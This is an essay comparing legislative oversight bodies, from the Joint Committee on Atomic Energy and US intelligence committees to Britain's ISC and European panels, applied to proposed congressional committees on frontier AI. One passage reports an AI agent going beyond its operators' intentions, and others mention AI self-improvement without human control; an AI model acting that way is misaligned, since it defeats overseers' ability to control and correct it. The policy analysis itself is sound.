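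The history of radiation limits is the strongest evidence for having rival committees. Gofman and Tamplin could take their case to Muskie because his subcommittee's responsibility for pollution let it take up radiation, even though the JCAE controlled atomic energy bills. Many committees already deal with AI, but one industry can give money to members of all of them. Rival committees also need independent evidence. Gofman and Tamplin could publish their calculations because much of the data on radiation and cancer was open to other scientists, whereas researchers who leave an AI company usually cannot take its test results with them.

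## Why some oversight bodies last and others are abolished

Rival committees gave nuclear critics a hearing and eventually took over the work of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE). Congress abolished the JCAE in 1977, after 31 years, the same year the House created its intelligence committee. The House and Senate intelligence committees have always had less power than the JCAE and were created by resolution rather than statute, but they have lasted about fifty years.

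### The decline of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

While atomic energy meant secret weapons and a few experimental plants, most members of Congress left it to the JCAE. By the early 1970s utilities were building reactors in many states, and more members had voters who lived near one. In public hearings from January 1972 to mid-1973, some engineers from the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling would work if a reactor lost its normal coolant. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, so members also began to worry about the spread of weapons.

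According to the Congressional Research Service, some of the JCAE's members now questioned its commitment to nuclear power. Several wanted to turn it into a joint committee on all forms of energy, and others resisted. The disagreement weakened the committee because Congress had almost always followed it when its members were united.

Dixy Lee Ray, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1973, took advantage of the split. The JCAE had always insisted on the final say over any reorganisation of the agency's staff. Ray moved reactor safety research out of the division that developed reactors, without asking the committee. Some members and staff resented this and others admired her for it, but the change stood.

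According to a December 1974 White House memo held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, many members outside the committee also felt inadequately informed about nuclear matters, although the JCAE published numerous unclassified reports. That July, the JCAE had voted unanimously for a bill that would require it to report to both chambers every year.

On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library called the separation of regulation from development "a reform long sought by many groups". The split also ended the special position of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The AEC had dealt with one committee on one subject, but the agency that inherited its research also worked on coal and solar power, which other committees already oversaw.

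Three days earlier, the House had given one of its own committees a limited role in nuclear policy. In January 1973, the House had set up a select committee under Richard Bolling, a Missouri Democrat, to redraw committee boundaries. Bolling's first draft, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the House of Representatives* (2003), would have changed the jurisdiction of 16 of the 21 standing committees and moved radiation from the JCAE to a new committee on energy and the environment.

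Accounts differ on how much of this survived in Bolling's final plan. The Congressional Research Service's study of the JCAE says his committee recommended taking civilian nuclear power away from the JCAE. The League of Conservation Voters' *1974 Scorecard Vote* (1974), an environmental group's rating of members' votes, says the plan before the House left the JCAE in charge of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Bolling's committee may have dropped the idea after the draft met resistance.

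The House rejected Bolling's plan anyway, voting 203–165 on 8 October 1974 for a milder one by Julia Butler Hansen, a Washington Democrat. Environmental groups supported Hansen's plan partly because it gave the Interior Committee oversight of non-military nuclear energy, including waste. They also feared that Bolling's plan would put environmental rules and energy production under one committee, which energy companies could then dominate. The JCAE still handled all the nuclear bills, but the Interior Committee could now hold its own hearings on reactors and build up a staff that understood them.

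### The abolition in 1977

The JCAE lost many of its defenders just before the decisive votes. Chet Holifield and Craig Hosmer left Congress at the end of 1974. Two years later, John Pastore and Stuart Symington retired and three other senators on the committee lost their seats, so more than half of its Senate members left at the same time.

Congress then dismantled the committee in stages.

| Date in 1977 | What happened | Effect on the JCAE |
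|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The House adopted its rules for the new Congress | It lost its power over House bills |
| 4 February | The Senate reorganised its own committees | Senate committees took over its subjects |
| 31 March | The Senate passed a bill to abolish it | None yet |
| 5 August | The House passed an amended bill, and the Senate agreed the same day | The bill went to the president |
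| 20 September | President Carter signed the bill | It ceased to exist |

The abolition of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took effect when the president signed the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 95-110* (1977), which repealed the committee's founding chapter from the date of enactment. Two reference works give dates that are too early. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice* (2017), a guide to the chamber's procedure, says the committee terminated on 4 January. The Congressional Research Service gives 5 August, the date of a vote, but illustrates that vote with a newspaper passage printed in January.

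Because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, the House could disable the JCAE even though a statute had created it. The 1946 Act required both chambers to send atomic energy bills to the committee, but neither could be forced to keep doing so. The statute made the committee harder to abolish formally, which took both chambers, the president and more than eight months, but it did not keep the committee in work meanwhile. Similarly, the Office of Technology Assessment is defunct although its founding statute remains law.

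Press reports at the time attributed the House vote to liberal Democrats who wanted to slow the growth of nuclear power and pay more attention to health and the spread of weapons. But other committees also stood to gain jurisdiction. The House gave military uses to Armed Services, regulation of the industry to Interior, exports to International Relations, research to Science, and a share of power plant regulation to Commerce. Some of the JCAE's own members also benefited. Melvin Price, its senior House Democrat, already chaired Armed Services, and Senator Henry Jackson, another long-serving member, became chairman of the Senate committee that took over civilian nuclear development.

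Executive agencies still had to volunteer information to Congress, as the 1946 statute required, after the JCAE was abolished. *Public Law 95-110* provided that any mention of the JCAE in another law would mean whichever committees had jurisdiction over the matter. Those committees also inherited the JCAE's right to borrow agency staff, though they had to repay the agency and get written permission from their chamber's administration committee. A law requiring AI developers to report to Congress could refer to "the committees with jurisdiction" in the same way, so that the duty would survive any later reorganisation.

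### Why the intelligence committees have survived

A committee with permanent status in its chamber's rules has some protection, because it continues unless members act to end it. The Senate's 1976 resolution creating its intelligence committee stays in force until the Senate changes it. The House readopts its rules every two years, but each new majority starts from the old text, which includes the House intelligence committee.

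Other committees with the same status have been abolished. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, the House added a permanent Select Committee on Aging to its rules in January 1975 and removed it in January 1993. In 1975 the House also abolished a standing committee, the Internal Security Committee, the successor to the Un-American Activities Committee, which had pursued suspected communists.

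Being named in law as a recipient of reports gives an oversight committee little protection. Many laws name the intelligence committees, which would complicate a merger, but laws also named the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), and Congress redirected all of those references with one sentence. Writing an annual authorization bill also explains little about which committees last. The JCAE wrote one every year and still lost its powers, while the intelligence committees survived nearly six years without getting theirs enacted.

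Members' willingness to serve may matter more. Voters rarely reward intelligence work, but members still want the seats, which bring access to secrets and a public role in foreign policy. When Speaker Kevin McCarthy kept the Democrats Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell off the House committee in January 2023, both protested. Party leaders also have a direct interest in the committees, since they choose the members and receive the most sensitive briefings.

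Shared jurisdiction is probably the best explanation for why the intelligence committees have lasted and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not. Rival committees already have members on the intelligence committees and handle much of the related legislation and funding, so they would gain little beyond jurisdiction over the CIA if the intelligence committees were abolished. The Joint Committee had shared almost none of its jurisdiction until 1974, so abolishing it gave five House committees new areas to oversee.

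Atomic energy became an ordinary industry, with plants, customers and local opponents, which weakened the case for overseeing it through one secretive committee, while intelligence has stayed secret. The scandals of the 1970s also discredited the informal oversight that preceded the intelligence committees, and no one has campaigned to bring it back. AI is already an ordinary industry, so an AI committee with exclusive jurisdiction would immediately face the same rival committees as the JCAE did. It could reserve seats for their members, but sharing power this way has made the intelligence committees weaker overseers.

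### Panels that were meant to be temporary

In 1946 a joint committee on reorganising Congress recommended banning new special committees because it believed standing committees would have enough power to investigate, but Congress has kept creating special committees. A House select committee normally expires with the Congress that set it up, so its supporters need a new vote every two years to keep it.

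The most successful recent example is the House Select Committee on Homeland Security. The House created it in January 2003 to study whether the rules needed changing for the new Department of Homeland Security. This led the House to establish a standing committee in January 2005, at the start of the 109th Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committees*. The committee had a large new department to oversee, and the older committees kept much of their jurisdiction. The Transportation Committee, for example, still oversaw most of the Coast Guard's work.

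A panel can also last without any power over bills if enough people outside Congress want it. The Senate created its Special Committee on Aging in 1961. When senators considered ending it during the 1977 reorganisation, groups representing older people lobbied to keep it, and the Senate made it permanent. It still exists, while the House closed its counterpart in 1993.

Panels that one party regards as its own are less likely to last. House Democrats created a select committee on global warming in 2007, and Republicans ended it when they took control in 2011. Democrats created another climate committee in 2019, and Republicans let it lapse in 2023.

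In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, appointed 24 members, half from each party, to a House AI task force led by Jay Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu. The task force had no jurisdiction or subpoena power. It ended its work in December 2024 with a report containing 89 recommendations.

Obernolte wanted a select committee to carry out the recommendations. In early 2025 he told FedScoop (*California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI*) that the House needed "some kind of nucleus", whatever its form, to start legislation, and that existing policy committees were pushing back. The House did not create the select committee or assign any other body to track the 89 recommendations.

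The task force's leaders went on to work mostly within their own parties. Lieu became a leader of the House Democrats' AI commission in December 2025, and Obernolte's office released its own draft AI bill the following June. Obernolte had also planned to revive a bill to give researchers shared computing power and data. Committees in both chambers had approved that bill in the previous Congress, but it did not become law.

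The House could have handed the work to a subcommittee, as it did when its Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress expired. From 2019 to 2022, that panel proposed changes to how the House works. The House Administration subcommittee that took over has followed up the panel's recommendations, and it has the staff, the budget and a reason to keep checking what became of them.

### The China committee in January 2027

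The House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party will soon face the same test. The House created it in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. It cannot send bills to the floor, so its members write proposals and persuade other committees to take them up. Its leaders drafted the bill that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in March 2024.

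The committee's other main tool has been investigation. ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024) credits it with putting American investors in China on notice and revealing that Chinese tax programmes supported exports of fentanyl ingredients. The committee also got the Department of Homeland Security to inspect more small packages, because a loophole for them let importers bring in goods made with forced labour.

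Democrats will decide in January 2027 whether to renew the House select committee on China, the first time it has faced a change of party control. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026), Gregory Meeks is trying to bring it under the Foreign Affairs Committee, which he is expected to chair and which he says is ready to oversee the administration's China policy. As with the JCAE, a chairman who would take over the separate panel's subject wants to end the panel.

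In a statement published on 9 November, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, asked for the committee to continue, citing its bipartisan record and the competition over AI (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). It also has Democratic support. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* (2026), the former Biden official Rush Doshi and the consultant Michael Wessel conceded that it overlaps with standing committees and two existing commissions on China, but argued that each standing committee considers only its own part of China policy. They also reported that some Democratic foreign policy groups that opposed the committee's creation now want to keep it with new priorities.

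Standing committees could raise the same objection to a select committee on AI, and it could make the same reply. If Democrats close the China committee or fold it into Foreign Affairs, members considering an AI panel will have a recent reason to doubt that a committee without jurisdiction can outlast the majority that created it.

### Lasting without working

A committee can survive for decades and still miss the problems it was set up to find. Loch Johnson, a former Church Committee aide, described a cycle in intelligence oversight. Members pay little attention until a scandal or disaster fills the news. They then investigate intensively, pass reforms and watch the agencies closely until their interest fades. The main scandals and disasters since the 1970s fit this pattern.

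| Alarm | What Congress did afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1974: reports that the CIA had spied on Americans | Created the intelligence committees |
| 1986: secret arms sales to Iran | Gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989 and required written findings in 1991 |
| 1994: arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow since 1985 | Required agencies to tell the FBI at once about suspected leaks to foreign powers |
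| 2001: the September 11 attacks | Created a director of national intelligence in 2004 |
| 2013: Edward Snowden's leaks | Ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015 |

The intelligence committees existed during every alarm except the one in 1974, and they had a right to information copied from that of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE). In 2004 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might ask whether the committees were using that right properly or whether it had become less effective. It seems that the committees were not using it properly and that it had also become less effective. In the mid-1980s the CIA was losing its Soviet agents, which should have led investigators to Aldrich Ames, but it did not properly tell the committees. Members who did know about problems often failed to act on them. Amy Zegart counted 340 recommendations for improving intelligence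 in major reports between the end of the Cold War and September 2001, and found that the government had fully carried out only 35.

Johnson's cycle may make the committees look worse than they are, since scandals are public and successful oversight of secret programmes usually is not. The House intelligence committee understood the CIA's operation in Nicaragua and changed the law well before the Iran scandal. In 1982 its first chairman, Edward Boland, won a ban on using CIA money to overthrow Nicaragua's government, and in 1984 Congress cut off almost all aid to the rebels. White House staff then evaded the law by raising money elsewhere, including from the arms sales to Iran.

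The reforms that kept working between scandals did not rely on committee members' attention. The CIA's inspector general finished a critical review of the agency's secret prisons in 2004, nearly five years before the Senate intelligence committee voted to study them. Members' attention to an AI committee set up after an accident would probably fade too, so the committee would need permanent investigators with a right to see developers' records.

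## Parliamentary committees and expert bodies in other countries

Some countries oversee their secret agencies in ways that Congress has not tried. Germany and Norway use investigators who are not sitting legislators. Germany's parliament employs one full-time for its intelligence panel, and Norway's elects outsiders to inspect the agencies. Britain and Canada rely on sitting legislators, as the United States does, but their prime ministers choose the candidates and can remove passages from the reports.

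### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

The Intelligence Services Act 1994 created the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) to examine the spending, administration and policy of MI5, which handles domestic security, MI6, which spies abroad, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The prime minister appointed its nine members from both Houses of Parliament after consulting the leader of the opposition, without a vote in either House. The committee reported to the prime minister, who could remove sensitive passages before Parliament saw its reports. Agency heads could refuse to hand over details of sources, methods or operations, and a minister could withhold other material.

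The Justice and Security Act 2013 made the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) a committee of Parliament. The prime minister still nominates the members, but each House now votes on the nominees from its own membership. A House can reject a nominee but cannot propose anyone else. Ministers cannot serve, and the members elect their own chair. The committee may examine past operations of significant national interest, but it can examine a current one only if the prime minister asks it to or the government volunteers the information.

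Agency heads lost the right to refuse requests in 2013, and only a minister can now veto one. A minister may do so if the material is sensitive and disclosure would harm national security. A second, much wider ground covers anything a minister could properly refuse to give an ordinary Commons committee.

The committee's two inquiries into the treatment of terrorism suspects show what better access can achieve. In 2007 it found no evidence that British agencies were complicit in "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of suspects to places where they might face torture. In 2018, after reading about 40,000 original documents, it reported that the agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations in 28 cases. The new powers explain only part of the difference, because papers found in Libya in 2011 had already revealed some of this involvement. The committee ended the second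 inquiry early because Theresa May, then prime minister, refused to let it question officers who had held junior posts at the time. The Senate's study of CIA detention had a similar gap.

The ISC's rights to information cover only government. In 2014 it reported on the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby by two Islamist extremists. Five months before the attack, one of the killers had discussed murdering a soldier with an extremist abroad on an American company's online service. The company, which newspapers identified as Facebook, had not told the authorities. The committee learned of the conversation from the British agencies, which had received it only after the murder.

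### The Russia report and the contest for the chair

The Intelligence and Security Committee lets the agencies ask for deletions before it publishes a report. If it rejects a request and the agency still expects serious damage, the agency's head must appear before the committee to argue the case, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). The text then goes to the prime minister. The committee cannot publish until he confirms that nothing in the report would harm the agencies' work, or until it has removed what he objects to. It marks each deletion in the published report with asterisks.

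The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) began an inquiry into Russian activity in Britain in November 2017 and sent the finished report to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019. Members expected him to clear it within ten days, but his office said it needed longer. Parliament dissolved for an election on 6 November, which automatically dissolved the committee too. Johnson cleared the report the day after he won the election in December, but there was no committee to publish it, and he did not nominate new members until July 2020.

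The Intelligence and Security Committee's report on Russia came out on 21 July 2020, nine months after it reached Prime Minister Boris Johnson. It found that the government had not tried to establish whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The committee asked for an assessment, and the government refused on the day the report came out. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, thinks the delay in publication seemed to be about the committee's conclusions rather than secrets.

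Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the prime minister delete material from the Intelligence and Security Committee's reports only to protect the intelligence agencies' work. But it sets no deadline for the prime minister to reply to the committee, so an embarrassing report can be held back without deleting anything. The US Senate's release procedure, by contrast, gives the president five days to object.

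Johnson had less control over who led the new committee. He wanted Chris Grayling, a former transport secretary, and Conservatives held five of the nine seats. But on 15 July 2020 Julian Lewis, a Conservative who had previously served on the committee, joined the four opposition members in voting for himself and won by five votes to four. The Conservatives suspended him from their parliamentary party for more than five months, but they could not remove him from the chair, which he held until 2024. The committee published the Russia report six days after electing him.

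The secret ballot gave the nine committee members some independence from the prime minister who had nominated them, but only because one member of the governing party was willing to accept punishment. Under the earlier system, the prime minister chose the chair, so the opposition's votes would have made no difference.

Parliament has recently had the ISC, instead of ministers, decide what can be deleted from government papers. On 4 February 2026 the Commons demanded government papers about Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. It used a humble address, a formal request to the monarch that ministers by convention obey. The government had to refer to the ISC any deletions it proposed on grounds of national security or international relations. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2026) reports that members examined one such deletion on 5 March and directed the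 government to make it. In November the Cabinet Office's most senior official, Catherine Little (2026), told the committee that officials were preparing more papers and might refer further passages.

This procedure lets people who can read the secret material decide whether it stays secret, and the government cannot delay a report simply by withholding its approval. But a humble address covers only papers that ministers hold, so it would not oblige an AI company to produce anything.

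### Staff, money and the Cabinet Office

The ISC's staff are employees of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. This caused little difficulty in 1994, when the committee oversaw only the three agencies. In 2013 it also began overseeing the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat, both parts of the Cabinet Office. The department has since controlled the budget and staff of a committee that oversees parts of it.

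The two sides agreed in 2013 that this was untenable, but they could not find a way to move the staff into Parliament, so the department promised safeguards instead. The Intelligence and Security Committee said that officials had "completely ignored" those promises in recent years and had put its staff under exceptional pressure. The Record's *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference* reported that the committee's chair, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards.

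The committee's resources shrank as its work grew. In 2013 it had an allocation of 15.1 full-time posts and £1.84 million a year. By 2024–25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine posts and £1.425 million. Over the same period the Joint Intelligence Organisation grew from just over 50 staff to 116, and the secretariat from just over 100 to more than 233. The organisations the committee oversees now spend £3 billion a year more than they did in 2014. The committee said it had at times been unable to perform its legal duties.

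Ministers agreed to some of the Intelligence and Security Committee's requests. Shortly before the 2024 election the deputy prime minister approved 15 extra posts, but officials did not act on the decision before Parliament dissolved. In December 2025 the prime minister replied to the committee's annual report in four sentences, welcoming its "independent and important oversight" but not addressing its complaints (Starmer 2025, *Intelligence and Security Committee Annual Report 2023 to 2025*). By April 2026 the Cabinet Office had agreed to the budget and staffing that the committee wanted, according to a minister's written answer (Jarvis 2026, *Intelligence and Security Committee*). When an MP asked the next month whether this included money for legal advice independent of the government, another minister, Nick Thomas-Symonds (2026), declined to comment on the committee's resourcing decisions.

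More money does not change who employs the committee's staff. The committee wants an independent office linked to Parliament, and thinks the government will probably have to amend the 2013 Act to create it. Congress pays its own committees' staff, so American agencies cannot cut an investigation's budget in this way.

### Canada, Germany and Norway

| Body | Who chooses the members | Who reads the files | What it can compel | Who controls publication |
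|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | The prime minister nominates, and each House votes | Members and staff | Agency information, unless a minister vetoes it | The prime minister, after consulting the committee |
| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | The prime minister, after consulting party leaders | Members and staff | Most government files, but no witnesses | The prime minister, within a deadline |
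| Germany: Parliamentary Control Panel | The Bundestag, by a majority of all its members | Members, the permanent representative and staff | Files, site visits and testimony from officials | The panel, by a two-thirds vote, subject to secrecy rules |
| Norway: EOS Committee | The Storting, from people who are not sitting members | Members and staff, directly in the agencies' systems | Access to files and premises, and testimony | The committee, for unclassified reports |

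Canada's committee, created by a 2017 Act, resembles the British one as it was before 2013. The prime minister effectively picks the chair and the members, who come from both chambers. The committee is not formally part of Parliament. Departments must supply most relevant files, but not cabinet papers or the identities of confidential sources. Ministers can also withhold some operational details if they give their reasons. Unlike members of the US Congress, committee members who reveal secrets cannot rely on parliamentary immunity.

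A Canadian prime minister can order deletions from a committee report only on specified grounds, such as harm to national security. The revised report must state how much was removed and why. The prime minister must put it before Parliament within thirty sitting days of receiving it, even if the committee is not functioning. A similar rule in Britain would have led to the publication of the Russia report early in 2020.

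The committee's dependence on the prime minister led to a dispute in 2021. The House of Commons ordered the government to produce papers about two scientists dismissed from a high-security laboratory in Winnipeg, but the government offered them to the committee instead. Opposition parties refused because it was not a committee of Parliament, and the Conservatives withdrew their members from it. The parties later agreed that a small group of MPs would read the papers and three former judges would decide what to publish. More than 600 pages came out in February 2024, with far fewer redactions than before.

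Former judges could also settle disputes between a legislature and an AI developer over trade secrets. They do not face re-election and have no commercial interest in the result. But they would need technical advice to tell whether a passage on a model's weaknesses would help an attacker or merely embarrass the company.

Legislators who read secret files may still misinterpret them. In 2024 the Canadian committee reported that some members of Parliament had been "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign interference, but it could not publish their names. Marie-Josée Hogue, a judge leading a public inquiry, examined the intelligence and found no evidence of traitors in Parliament. She also thought some of the committee's findings were more definite than the evidence behind them.

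In Germany, the Bundestag, the lower house, elects the intelligence oversight panel from its own members, and the government has no part in the choice. Each candidate needs votes from a majority of all members, so the majority can exclude opponents. In 2025 the Bundestag rejected candidates from the far-right AfD, the largest opposition party, and Heidi Reichinnek, one of the Left party's leaders.

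The government must tell the panel about the intelligence services' general activities and especially important operations. The panel can also demand files, visit the services' offices and question their employees. Employees must answer truthfully and can approach the panel without their superiors' permission. The government may refuse access only on limited grounds, such as protecting sources, and must explain why. Two-thirds of the panel can take a dispute with the government to the Federal Constitutional Court.

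Even with these rights, the Bundestag could not see some files. In 2015 Germans learned that their foreign intelligence service had used search terms from America's National Security Agency to spy on European targets. A separate Bundestag inquiry asked to see the terms that the service had rejected. The government refused because the list came from an ally, and instead let a former federal judge, Kurt Graulich, read it and report. Opposition members objected that they could not check his conclusions, but the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016.

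That year the Bundestag created the post of permanent representative to carry out the panel's regular investigations. The holder must be qualified to serve as a judge and has a five-year term, renewable once. He works on the panel's instructions and can use its rights to read files and question officials. The first, Arne Schlatmann, had been a senior official in the Interior Ministry, so he brought both experience and ties to the government, as American committee staff often do. Members still decide what to investigate and whether to publish an assessment. Publication requires a two-thirds vote, and any member can then add a dissent.

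Norway separates inspection from politics more fully. The EOS Committee, named after the Norwegian words for intelligence, surveillance and security, started work in 1996. Norway's parliament, the Storting, elects the committee's seven members for up to five years and can re-elect them once. Former politicians often serve alongside lawyers and other specialists.

Members and staff of Norway's EOS Committee visit the services and search their computer systems themselves, so the agencies do not choose which documents they see. They cannot normally demand the most sensitive details of foreign intelligence, such as the identities of sources. In 2019 the committee told the Storting that the Police Security Service had unlawfully collected information about Norwegians' air travel. The committee writes its own unclassified reports, but must check with the services that the reports contain no secrets.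 If it thinks the Storting needs classified information, it tells the Storting, which decides whether to request it.

The committee mainly checks whether the services obeyed the law, usually afterwards. It cannot give them orders or judge whether a lawful programme was wise, and it relies on the Storting to act on its findings. Such inspectors would have little to check inside an American AI company until Congress had written rules for developers. Once the rules existed, they would be well placed to check compliance, because a legislature could choose them for technical skill and they would have no election campaigns for companies to fund.

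### Parliament and the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government rather than Parliament founded in November 2023, already examines company secrets. Its staff test leading models, often before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

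Companies have refused access before. The Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs asked the next government to name the developers responsible. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access resumed after 17 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

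Ministers have been reluctant to give the institute legal powers. When an MP asked about them in July 2025, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to supervise most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The reply did not address dangers that arise inside a developer before anyone outside uses the model.

It is also unclear which committee should oversee the institute. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department that had housed it, and the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Since then, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has done the most to question it, although that committee's formal remit is the business department. In September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained that the institute had left a meeting request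 unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

MPs have learned some general facts from ministers. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement of 7 September, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He also disclosed that the institute itself had reported an incident in which an AI agent went beyond its operators' intentions. When Byrne's committee asked about the government's plans for regulation, Narayan (2026) enclosed a copy of an article he had written for *The Times*.

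On 13 October Byrne's committee questioned the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on the same afternoon. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) also lists the former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler as witnesses. Hearing all the witnesses in one afternoon let MPs put the critics' claims to the companies immediately. Byrne said afterwards that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when it would act.

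The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including that the institute has no legal right to access models and that incident reporting is not mandatory. The report also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

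Commons committees can order people to produce documents, but enforcing the order is difficult unless the person is in Britain. In November 2018 the digital committee wanted internal Facebook papers that a California court had sealed. Ted Kramer, whose software company was suing Facebook, had copies with him on a visit to London. The serjeant at arms, the official who enforces the Commons' orders, had him escorted to Parliament, where he handed over the papers. The committee published about 250 pages. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, declined several invitations to testify and faced no penalty.

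As with embedded assessors in America, companies might share less with the institute if a committee published the institute's unreleased test results. The ISC has secure computers and vetted staff, so it is better equipped to receive the results in confidence. According to DSIT, the former science department, the institute works with the national security community and draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The ISC oversees GCHQ but not the institute, because the committee's 2013 agreement with the prime minister does not list the institute.

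In June 2026 the government agreed to seek a new Commons committee on the spending and programmes of Britain's nuclear weapons enterprise (Defence Nuclear Enterprise, 2026). For AI, it would be simpler to add the AI Security Institute to the list of bodies that the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees, since the prime minister and the ISC could amend their agreement without a new law. The ISC could then ask for the institute's test results, subject to a minister's veto, but it would still have no right to records that a company had chosen not to share with the institute.

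## Committee designs proposed for frontier AI

Britain could put its AI Security Institute under an existing committee by amending an agreement. Congress has no committee that could take on oversight of AI developers so easily, and since September 2026 several Democrats have proposed creating one. The idea gained support in November, when Democrats won both chambers and Chris Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, for majority leader. By then, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026), Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly.

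### A Senate select committee

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the leaders of both parties in September asking them to create a Senate select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* cites two warnings from people at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned over what he called an industry-wide rush to build AI systems that can improve themselves. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist who stayed, then wrote that the chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade was more than 10 per cent. Gallego argued that Congress did not have to settle such probabilities before acting.

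Gallego's committee would have subpoena power and members and leaders from both parties. It would hold hearings on threats to national security, study AI's effects on work, children, privacy, elections and energy, and recommend legislation. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar proposal on 29 September. He thought Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

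John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who had just won re-election, took up the idea in a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen on 19 November (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" for regulating AI and suggested a select committee that would complement the existing committees and keep a "constant spotlight on AI". He also wanted Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without human control. A few days earlier, he had compared regulating frontier models to regulating nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026).

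The need for constant attention is a good reason to create a separate committee. The intelligence committees' worst failures came when members lost interest between scandals, and a senator on Commerce or Judiciary has many other subjects to follow. But Hickenlooper also wrote that the committee would position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. Republicans closed both of the House Democrats' climate committees when they took control, and they would have the same reason to close this one.

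Gallego's shared leadership would reduce that risk but make the committee easier to block. If the parties had equal numbers, as on the Senate's ethics committee, the Democrats could not issue a subpoena without a Republican vote. His committee would also depend on others to turn its recommendations into bills. The House AI task force was also evenly divided, and nobody took charge of its 89 recommendations after it closed.

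### Joint committees

Van Hollen's reply to Hickenlooper, which also proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, called for a bipartisan joint committee because AI affects every standing committee in the Senate. According to Giella, the joint committee would hear from a range of experts and work on bipartisan legislation. Van Hollen also promised to bring existing bipartisan bills to a vote and to give the current committees a stronger role in overseeing the industry. He did not want Congress to wait for the new committee before acting.

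On 7 December, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, proposed a stronger joint committee "with full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry", citing the nuclear committee of the 1940s as the model (Slotkin, 2026). She also wanted an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models and building new data centres (Popli, 2026).

Slotkin presumably means that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) could write one bill and send it to both chambers, since no committee can pass a law by itself. Congress could give a joint committee on AI the same power, which would help because an AI bill could otherwise need approval from several committees in each chamber. But the JCAE also received information steadily from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was legally required to supply it. An AI committee with only the JCAE's power over bills would still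 depend on what companies chose to share.

Critics of the joint committee proposed by the 9/11 Commission doubted that it could work when different parties controlled the two chambers. A joint committee created under Slotkin's plan would not face that problem before January 2029, because Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027.

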